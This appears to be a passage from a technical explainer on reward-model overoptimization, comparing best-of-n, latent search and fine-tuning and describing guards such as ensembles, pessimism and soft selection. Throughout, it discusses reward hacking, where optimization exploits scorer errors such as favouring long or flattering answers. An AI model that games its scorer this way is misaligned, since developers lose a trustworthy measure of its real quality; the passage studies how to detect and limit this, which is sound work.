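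The total compute each method needs depends on how often the company will use the result. Suppose fine-tuning takes as much compute as generating 3 million answers. Best-of-16 needs 15 extra answers for every prompt, so fine-tuning uses less compute in total after 200,000 prompts. Choosing among finished policies takes extra compute only once, during selection. Scoring 100 assistants on 400 questions takes 40,000 answers, and the winner then needs no more compute to run than any other assistant of its size.

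The most useful comparison is the highest true value each method reaches when the developer must use a fixed number of human labels to decide where to stop. A method with a high peak is less attractive if the peak is so narrow that the developer will probably miss it.

### The closest experiments

No published study seems to have run all three methods at a range of strengths on one policy family, with one learned scorer and a separate measure of true value. *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, using an image generator called SANA-Sprint. It measured quality with GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

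| Method | GenEval score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Best-of-n | 0.79 | 15 |
| Gradient search over the noise | 0.81 | 30 |
| Network trained to improve the noise | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 0.67 | – |

Direct fine-tuning was the only method that made the generator worse, although it used the same combination of four scorers as the gradient search and the trained noise network. The damage was greater when the generator refined each image over four steps instead of one. In that case, fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.62.

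The results favour leaving the generator frozen, but they do not isolate the effect of freezing it. The noise network was trained with a penalty on large changes to the noise. Direct fine-tuning had no corresponding KL penalty, which is too hard to compute for this kind of generator, and this may explain much of the difference. The comparison also includes only one strength of each method, and a shorter fine-tuning run might have given better results.

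A smaller experiment in the same paper, which scored images by how red they were, shows how quickly unpenalized fine-tuning can go wrong. Eyring and colleagues had to set the learning rate for fine-tuning ten times lower than for the noise network, because otherwise the generator produced pure red images after a few training steps.

Some evidence comes from policies, but none of it covers all three methods. In the Minecraft experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the better method could depend on the conditions. On the obsidian task, full fine-tuning scored 62.2% against 57.2% for goal tuning in familiar conditions, but 6.0% against 8.2% in changed ones. In the robot experiments by Rho and colleagues, fine-tuning did better because the new behaviour was almost absent from the original policy.

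These results can all be right, because fine-tuning has an advantage when the family lacks the desired behaviour, and a frozen network has one when the family already has that behaviour and the scorer or the data is unreliable.

### An experiment that could separate them

A simulated humanoid would be a suitable test case because Sikchi and colleagues have shown that its behavioral foundation model contains better policies than the zero-shot ones. A researcher could define true value with a known reward function, use it to label 5,000 pairs of clips, and train a preference model on the labels. Best-of-n would use the preference model to score up to 10,000 random codes. Latent search and fine-tuning would start from the same sample and follow the same model's scores.

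The researcher would record true value, proxy score, scorer queries, compute and the change in behaviour at about ten strengths for each method, and would tune each method's settings with the same number of trial runs. They would need to repeat everything with perhaps 20 preference models trained on different comparisons, because one scorer's mistakes might happen to favour one of the methods.

The three curves would coincide if true value depended only on how far a method had raised the proxy score. If fine-tuning's curve started to fall at a lower proxy score than the others, the extra freedom to change the weights would itself be harmful. A second version of the test could use a behaviour that no code produces, to show how much fine-tuning gains from its wider range of possible behaviours.

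### A model simple enough to solve

A linear model can show why the same search might help in one family and do harm in another. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real system. Let each policy have a code z with d components, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Its true value is

J(z) = w·z − 0.05|z|²,

where w is a direction of length 1. Moving along w improves the policy, but codes far from the origin are penalized. The proxy score is ŵ·z, where each component of ŵ equals the corresponding component of w plus an independent error with variance 0.01. The proxy therefore has the direction slightly wrong and misses the penalty entirely.

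The errors in all d components add up to a squared length of about 0.01d. The cosine of the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one is then typically

c = 1/√(1 + 0.01d).

With 50 dimensions, c is 0.82, so most of a step that raises the proxy goes in the right direction. With 10,000 dimensions, c is only 0.10, even though the error in each component is no larger.

Best-of-1,000 picks the code that lies furthest along the proxy's direction, at an average distance of 3.24, which raises w·z by 3.24c. The selected code's squared length is also about 9.6 higher than a typical code's, which reduces the gain by 0.48, to an average of 3.24c − 0.48.

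Gradient search starts from one random code. Because the proxy is linear, its gradient always points the same way, and after a distance t the average gain is

ct − 0.05t².

This peaks at t = 10c, where the gain is 5c², and turns negative beyond t = 20c.

| Dimensions | Cosine | Gain from best-of-1,000 | Best distance for gradient search | Gain at that distance | Search does harm beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
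| 50 | 0.82 | 2.2 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| 500 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | −0.16 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

In 50 dimensions, gradient search can gain 50% more than best-of-1,000, but only if it stops at about the right distance. In 10,000 dimensions, moving a distance of 8.2 would lower true value by 2.5. The proxy score would not reveal this loss, because it rises by 82 over that distance, compared with 10 in 50 dimensions. The rise is larger in 10,000 dimensions because the errors make ŵ longer.

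Best-of-n is also unsafe in the larger space. It helps most at n = 5, where true value rises by about 0.08, and does harm beyond roughly n = 60. Its advantage over gradient search is that it moves a limited distance. Even with a million candidates, the winner would lie less than 5 units along the proxy's direction, which a gradient search can pass in a few large steps.

Gradient search and best-of-n do almost equally well at equal proxy scores. To match the proxy score of best-of-1,000, gradient search has to move 3.24 units, which in 50 dimensions gains 2.1, compared with 2.2 for best-of-1,000. In this model, the result depends mostly on how far the method moves and the number of directions in which the scorer can be wrong, rather than on which method is used.

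More data would reduce the error in each direction. To bring the cosine back to 0.82 in 10,000 dimensions, the error variance would have to be 200 times smaller, which in ordinary regression takes roughly 200 times as many labels. A developer who goes from searching 50 latent directions to training thousands of weights may therefore need far more preference data to get the same protection against overoptimization.

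The extra directions might also contain more value, a possibility the model excludes by fixing the length of w at 1. If w had a length of 2.9 in 10,000 dimensions, true value could rise 2.9 times as steeply, and gradient search could again gain 3.3. This is the argument for fine-tuning when the original family is missing something important.

Other simplifications matter too. Real scorers are not linear, and their errors may be concentrated in a few habits instead of spread evenly over all directions. Changes to a network's weights differ greatly in how much they affect behaviour, so the number of weights would be a poor estimate of d. Random codes in this model are already bad in high dimensions, with an average penalty of 500 when d = 10,000, whereas a real search would normally start from a policy that works.

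### The methods side by side

Despite its limited reach, best-of-n can still overoptimize if n is too high. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model answer reasoning questions and used a public reward model to choose among its answers. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% at n = 512. On harder and more varied tasks, for which the reward model was less suitable, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which real annotators disagree, and performance declined once n exceeded 16.

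| | Best-of-n | Latent search | Gradient fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Listed policies, or responses the current policy already gives | Any policy with a code, including ones that random draws would almost never find | Policies outside the family |
| Ceiling on pressure | log N nats for a list of N policies; about log n − 1 nats for responses | None, unless the developer limits the distance or the number of steps | None, unless the developer adds a penalty or stops early |
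| Cost per use | Nothing extra for a chosen policy; n answers per prompt when choosing responses | Nothing extra for one fixed code; a full search each time if every output gets its own code | Nothing extra after training |
| Typical failure | One badly overrated candidate wins | The code moves to an extreme that the scorer overrates | The policy learns behaviour the scorer misjudges, or loses old skills |
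| Warning sign | The winner has an unusual habit, such as very long answers | The score is far above anything that random codes achieve | The proxy score rises while human win rates or results on old tasks fall |

### A decision procedure

It makes sense to try the methods in order of reach, because each gives the scorer's errors more room than the one before. A developer can proceed as follows:

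1. Decide what a good enough policy has to do, and how people or instruments will check it without using the scorer.
2. Test about 50 random members of the family this way. If none is good enough, good members probably make up less than 6% of the family.
3. If good members are reasonably common, use best-of-n, with n set from measured true values.
4. If they are rare or absent and the family has a latent code, search the code from a policy that already works, and limit how far its behaviour can change.
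5. If no code produces the required behaviour, fine-tune the weights, and collect new comparisons as the behaviour changes.

The policy that comes out of any of these steps still has to pass a test on fresh comparisons.

The company with 100 support assistants wants a replacement that customers prefer to the current assistant at least 55% of the time. People compare each of 50 randomly chosen assistants with the current one 40 times. The measured win rates average 48%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With so few comparisons, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so the true win rates have a standard deviation of about √(10² − 7.9²) = 6.1 points. If they are roughly normally distributed, about one assistant in eight meets the 55% target.

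The family therefore contains a dozen or so good candidates, and the company doesn't need to create new ones. It scores all 100 assistants with its preference model and has people compare each of the top five with the current assistant 200 times. The best of these wins 58% of its comparisons. Because this is the best of five results, the company runs 400 fresh comparisons, and the assistant wins 56%. That meets the target set in advance, so the company deploys the assistant. The company could not have used latent search, because the assistants are separate networks with no shared latent code. Fine-tuning might have produced a better assistant, but it would have required new comparisons and more testing.

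The robotics company needs its robot to step over 15-centimetre kerbs, but none of 50 random codes gets it over one. Before using the preference model, the company can check whether any policy in the family is capable of the task. A sensor can measure foot height, so the company searches for the code that gives the highest step without making the robot fall. This search doesn't use a preference model, so it can't exploit one's mistakes. From several starting codes, it never finds a step higher than 11 centimetres.

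Repeated failures at about the same height are fairly strong evidence that the family lacks a good code, but not proof, since a search can miss one. For a 10-centimetre kerb, the company could have used latent search alone to find the gait people liked best among those that cleared it. For 15 centimetres, it fine-tunes the network, starting from the code that reached 11. It does this in short rounds, collecting new comparisons of the robot's latest attempts in each, because the original clips contain no steps that high.

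After every round, the company also has the robot make 200 walks on flat ground, where the original policy falls on 2% of walks. If that rate hasn't changed, 10 or more falls would occur in less than 1% of such tests, so the company treats 10 or more as a reason to go back to the previous round. It also keeps the original weights, so that if the new policy clears the kerbs but walks less reliably elsewhere, the robot can use the new policy at kerbs and the original everywhere else.

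## Selection rules that limit overoptimization

A company can also reduce overoptimization by changing how it uses scores to choose a policy. It can lower the scores it trusts least, or pick at random among several high scorers, instead of always taking the highest score. These rules leave the policies unchanged, and most need no new human labels. Each has a setting that controls how cautious it is, and too cautious a setting loses the benefit of selecting.

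Many guards apply a principle called pessimism. They replace each score with

score − λ · uncertainty

and pick the highest result. In an earlier example, an unusual policy scored 3 with an error variance of 1, and an ordinary one scored 2 with an error variance of 0.25. With the variance as the uncertainty and λ = 1.5, the adjusted scores are 1.5 and 1.6, so the ordinary policy wins, as it should. If both had the same variance, the penalty would leave the ranking unchanged. Pessimism therefore helps only if the company can tell which scores are less reliable.

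### Scoring with an ensemble

According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much their scores differ. One alternative is to train a single model that predicts a variance along with each score.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies them to five assistants and three scorers, with λ = 0.5.

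| Assistant | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 7 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Assistant A has the highest mean, B the highest minimum, and C the highest variance-penalized mean. Selecting by minimum or variance-penalized mean avoids a bad choice if scorer 3's low score for A reflects a real fault, but passes over what may be the best assistant if scorer 3 is wrong.

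The selected policy also depends on λ. A is selected if λ is below 0.15, C if it is between 0.15 and 0.86, and B if it is above 0.86. These thresholds depend on the scale of the scores. If the scores ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the means would be ten times larger but the variances a hundred times larger, so λ = 0.5 would select B instead of C.

Selecting by the minimum score requires no λ, but the scorers must share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry model leaves arbitrary. Adding 4 to all of scorer 3's scores would not change any preference it predicts, yet A would then have the highest minimum. The company should first rescale the scorers so that each has the same average and spread over the same set of answers.

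Coste and colleagues tested these rules in a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on the same data but with different random seeds, which determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty showed any overoptimization, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Selecting by the mean did lead to overoptimization with the noisy labels, because one proxy's large overestimate can still raise the mean.

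Coste and colleagues found that, at the largest n, all three rules had higher gold scores than single scorers did on average, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Choosing n well for a single scorer would probably narrow the gap.

The minimum and the variance penalty were less effective in reinforcement learning, where they reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single scorer needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

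Using several scorers adds a modest amount of computation. Four scorers worked about as well as five, and each was a fine-tuned copy of a small pretrained model. For 100 assistants answering 400 questions, five scorers would produce 200,000 scores instead of the 40,000 from one scorer, but the assistants would not have to generate any more answers.

### Errors that every scorer shares

Suppose assistant E writes 1,500 words in reply to every question, and all three scorers overrate long answers, each giving E an 8 instead of a 4. Because the scorers agree, the variance penalty is zero. E's mean, minimum and variance-penalized mean are all 8, so E wins under every rule.

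Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models, but that some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members made similar errors. Members that differed in their pretraining seeds generalized better than members that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. An ensemble of five copies of one pretrained model, as in the 2023 experiments by Coste and colleagues, is therefore fairly weak.

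Adding members to an ensemble doesn't correct a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, training against its mean leads to the policy that is best according to the shared bias. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the related point that extra votes from correlated judges add little information.

The Gaussian example shows how much correlation costs. If k scorers each have an error variance of 1, and any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

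ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

With 100 policies, and a variance of 1 for both their true values and the scorer's errors, one scorer overrates the winner by 1.77 on average. Averaging five scorers with independent errors would reduce this to 0.46. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five scorers reduce it only to 1.19, and infinitely many would still leave 1.02. A company with money for a few more scorers should spend it on making their errors less correlated, for example by using different base models or comparisons from different annotators.

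### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a single reward model by checking whether an answer resembles ordinary ones, a method they call caution. They train a small second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representations of answers. The policy generates the training answers, so the method needs prompts but no preference labels. The second network's squared error is larger for answers unlike those it was trained on, and this error serves as the uncertainty estimate.

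They trained this network only on GSM8K's grade-school problems, then also tested it on two other sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on every task. On GSM8K, the combined rule peaked at 82.6%, above the reward model's peak of 79.3%, so it did more than prevent a decline. But most of the benefit came from choosing familiar answers, and on the two harder tasks the reward model made the choice worse. On BigBench-Hard, the combined rule scored 11.0%, below the 17.3% that the reward model alone reached at a smaller n.

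Two examples suggest why familiarity worked so well. On a problem about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first out of 1,000. The penalty for unfamiliar answers moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. An unfamiliar answer is often wrong in tasks where correct answers usually look alike, but in creative writing the same penalty could rule out the best work.

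The penalty's strength did not need precise tuning. Yu and colleagues put the scores and penalties on the same scale and varied the penalty's share of the weight. Shares of 60% and 80% gave final accuracies of 80.2% and 81.0% on GSM8K. Larger versions of the second network reproduced the representations more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, probably because they also reproduced unusual answers well. The penalty takes about as much computation as the score.

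This method can catch an error that a whole ensemble shares, but only if the overrated answer looks unusual. If mild flattery is common in the training answers, for example, a flattering answer gets no penalty.

### Choosing at random among high scorers

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks candidate i with probability

e^(score_i / T) / (sum of e^(score_j / T) over all n candidates).

The temperature T controls how random the choice is. With scores of 3, 2 and 0 and T = 1, the probabilities are 71%, 26% and 3%. With T = 0.25, the top scorer is chosen 98% of the time. The rule approaches ordinary best-of-n as T approaches zero, and a uniformly random pick as T grows. With very many candidates, the rule gives the same distribution as ideal training with a KL penalty of strength T.

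In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) implement the same rule in a different way to protect the people who supplied the preference data. Their private best-of-n adds random Gumbel noise to every score and picks the output with the highest result. The noise can be generated as −T log(−log U), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. This method selects each output with exactly the probability given by the formula above. If one person's data can change any score by at most Δ, setting T = 2Δ/ε limits the resulting change in any output's probability to a factor of at most e^ε.

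The noise also limits the hacking gap, which is the average amount by which the scorer overrates the chosen response. Suppose the errors are normal with mean 0 and variance v, and are independent of true value. The rule multiplies the probability of an error u by e^(u/T), so with many candidates its density becomes proportional to

e^(−u²/2v) · e^(u/T).

This is a normal curve with the same variance and a mean of v/T, so with v = 1 and T = 1, the gap approaches 1 as the company draws more candidates. The gap under ordinary best-of-n has no such limit. If all responses are equally good, it averages 2.51 at n = 100 and 3.85 at n = 10,000.

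Soft best-of-n also limits the gain in true value. If true values also have a variance of 1, soft best-of-n with T = 1 gains at most 1.00, whereas taking the best of 100 gains 1.77. With purely Gaussian errors, ordinary best-of-n keeps improving as n grows, so the soft version only reduces the gain. Soft best-of-n is useful when the highest scores are misleading, but the limit of v/T can then fail. If the errors have tails as thick as the Cauchy distribution's, the largest error grows so fast with n that it eventually outweighs any fixed amount of Gumbel noise.

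Khalaf and colleagues choose the temperature T with HedgeTune, which they also use to set n. From the same paired scores and true values, HedgeTune finds the temperature at which score percentile and true value have zero covariance among the responses the rule would select. While the covariance is positive, higher-scoring responses are still better on average, so a lower temperature would help. If it is negative, the rule already favours high scores too strongly.

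A synthetic test reversed the relation between score and true value for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about n = 50, the average true value was about 10% higher with soft best-of-n at a tuned temperature than with ordinary best-of-n. In tests with trained scorers, tuning n also avoided the decline, so randomness is not essential for avoiding it. The labels are the main cost, and the company needs new ones whenever it changes the scorer or the policy.

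Randomized selection can even do worse than scoring fewer candidates. The five policies in the earlier example have true values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, in order of increasing score. A soft choice based on percentiles averages a true value of at most 0.51, because it still gives the poor top scorer a 38% chance of being chosen. Scoring two policies at random and taking the higher scorer averages 0.55.

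### Rules whose guarantees hold as n grows

In ordinary best-of-n, the number of candidates, n, affects both the chance of finding a good response and how strongly selection favors high scores, which is why the method can fail at large n. Controlling selection strength separately lets a company draw more candidates without making the selection more extreme.

Huang and colleagues do this with InferenceTimePessimism. The rule has a caution setting β and works in three steps:

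1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, score − t) equals β.
3. Draw new responses and accept each with a probability proportional to its score's excess over t, stopping at the first acceptance.

Suppose five responses, standing in for the whole distribution, score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.47, and the responses scoring 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 have selection probabilities of 13%, 33% and 53%. With β = 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.78, and the responses scoring 0.8 and 1.0 have probabilities of 10% and 90%. Above the threshold, probability rises linearly with the score rather than exponentially, so a rare response with a huge score gets only a limited boost.

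This selection maximizes the average score minus β times a penalty called the chi-squared divergence. The penalty is the same (w − 1)² that Asadulaev and colleagues used to restrain their latent search, apart from a factor of one half, but here w is a response's new probability divided by its old one.

Leaving out constants, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β,

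where C is the coverage coefficient and ε the scorer's root-mean-square error. The best β is ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the total is 0.13, compared with 0.24 for best-of-n at its best n. The guarantee requires a large enough N, in this case at least several hundred, but it does not weaken as N grows further. Actual performance can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level.

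In a GSM8K test with 8,192 candidates, InferenceTimePessimism had the largest advantage over best-of-n with the weakest scorer, raising accuracy by 0.9% while best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. With the two strongest scorers, it raised accuracy by 12.0% and 12.4%, compared with 12.1% and 13.1% for best-of-n. The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because the researchers reported its results for the best β but did not tune n for best-of-n.

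Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison with 4,096 candidates and added private versions of both rules. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to unselected answers. The MMLU questions used here are multiple-choice exam questions in mathematics and chemistry.

| Rule | GSM8K, OASST scorer | GSM8K, Llama scorer | MMLU, Llama scorer | MMLU, Armo scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
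| Best-of-n | −5.2 | 7.6 | −12.7 | 8.4 |
| Private best-of-n | 0.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | 0.9 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Private InferenceTimePessimism | 0.8 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

The standard errors are about 1 point on GSM8K and 2 to 4 on MMLU, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The large differences show that the guards prevented serious losses with unsuitable scorers. A scorer's quality also depends on the task. The Llama scorer was the best of the four on GSM8K and the worst on MMLU, so a company can't rely on a scorer's general reputation when deciding whether it needs a guard.

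Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule that draws N candidates and picks one at random from the top ⌈N/M⌉. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, it picks from the top 50. The rule makes no response much more than M times as likely as it was before selection, so the part of the loss due to misranking is about Mε, where ε is now the share of random pairs that the scorer misranks. Drawing more candidates doesn't raise this term. Sriraman and Block also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse than this rule when the goal is a high win rate.

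A guarantee that holds as N grows does not protect against a badly chosen M. In an earlier example, true value equalled the score percentile except in the top 1%, where it was zero. With many candidates, the best M is about 7, with an average true value of 0.86, slightly above best-of-n's peak of 0.81. But with M = 100, the rule picks only from the bad 1%, and the average true value is close to zero, compared with 0.36 for best-of-100.

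### Using the guards on whole policies

An ensemble is easy to use on whole policies, but the company should average each scorer's results over all 400 questions before comparing the scorers. Suppose three scorers have independent errors on each answer, with a standard deviation of 1. If the company takes the lowest of the three scores for every answer and then averages, the result is 0.85 too low. If it averages first and then takes the lowest, the result is only about 0.04 too low, because most of the error on individual answers has averaged out. The remaining disagreement between scorers is about the policies' habits, which is the kind of error that matters here.

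A detector for unfamiliar answers also works for choosing among fixed assistants. The company can train it on the answers that people compared, then average its error over each assistant's answers. This would flag an assistant that always writes 1,500 words, but it might miss one that always agrees with the user, because each of that assistant's answers could look ordinary.

Settings tuned for single answers do not carry over to policies, because policy averages vary much less than single scores. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for single answers and 0.1 for policy averages. A temperature of 0.5 might suit the answers, but at that temperature a policy that scores one standard deviation higher than another would be only 1.2 times as likely to be chosen. The company has to estimate λ, T, β and M again from policy averages, preferably with some measured true values. HedgeTune could do this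 for T, but 100 finished assistants provide at most 100 data points, and if the company measured most of them, it would no longer need the scorer.

Random choice is also less attractive for policies than for responses. When a rule picks a new response for every prompt, good and bad draws average out, but a company that draws one assistant at random uses it for every prompt. The company can keep the benefit of the top-share rule by shortlisting the top 5 of 100 policies and using new human comparisons to choose among them.

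Pessimism, which means ranking policies by a cautious lower estimate of their value, can then be the wrong way to choose the shortlist. In *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) studied how to rank policies using only recorded data. They found that pessimism did not always reduce the gap between the best policy on the shortlist and the best one overall. Their method instead estimates a distribution of possible values for each policy. It draws many sets of values from these distributions, scores each ranking on each set, and keeps the ranking with the best average result for the company's purpose.

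Suppose three assistants have expected win rates of 60%, 59% and 57%, with standard errors of 1, 1 and 8 points. If the company must deploy one immediately, it should choose the first. If it can test two and keep the better one, it should test the first and third, which gives an expected win rate of 61.9%, compared with 60.2% for the first and second. The third assistant may be much better than the first, and if it is worse, the company can still deploy the first and has lost only the effort of testing.
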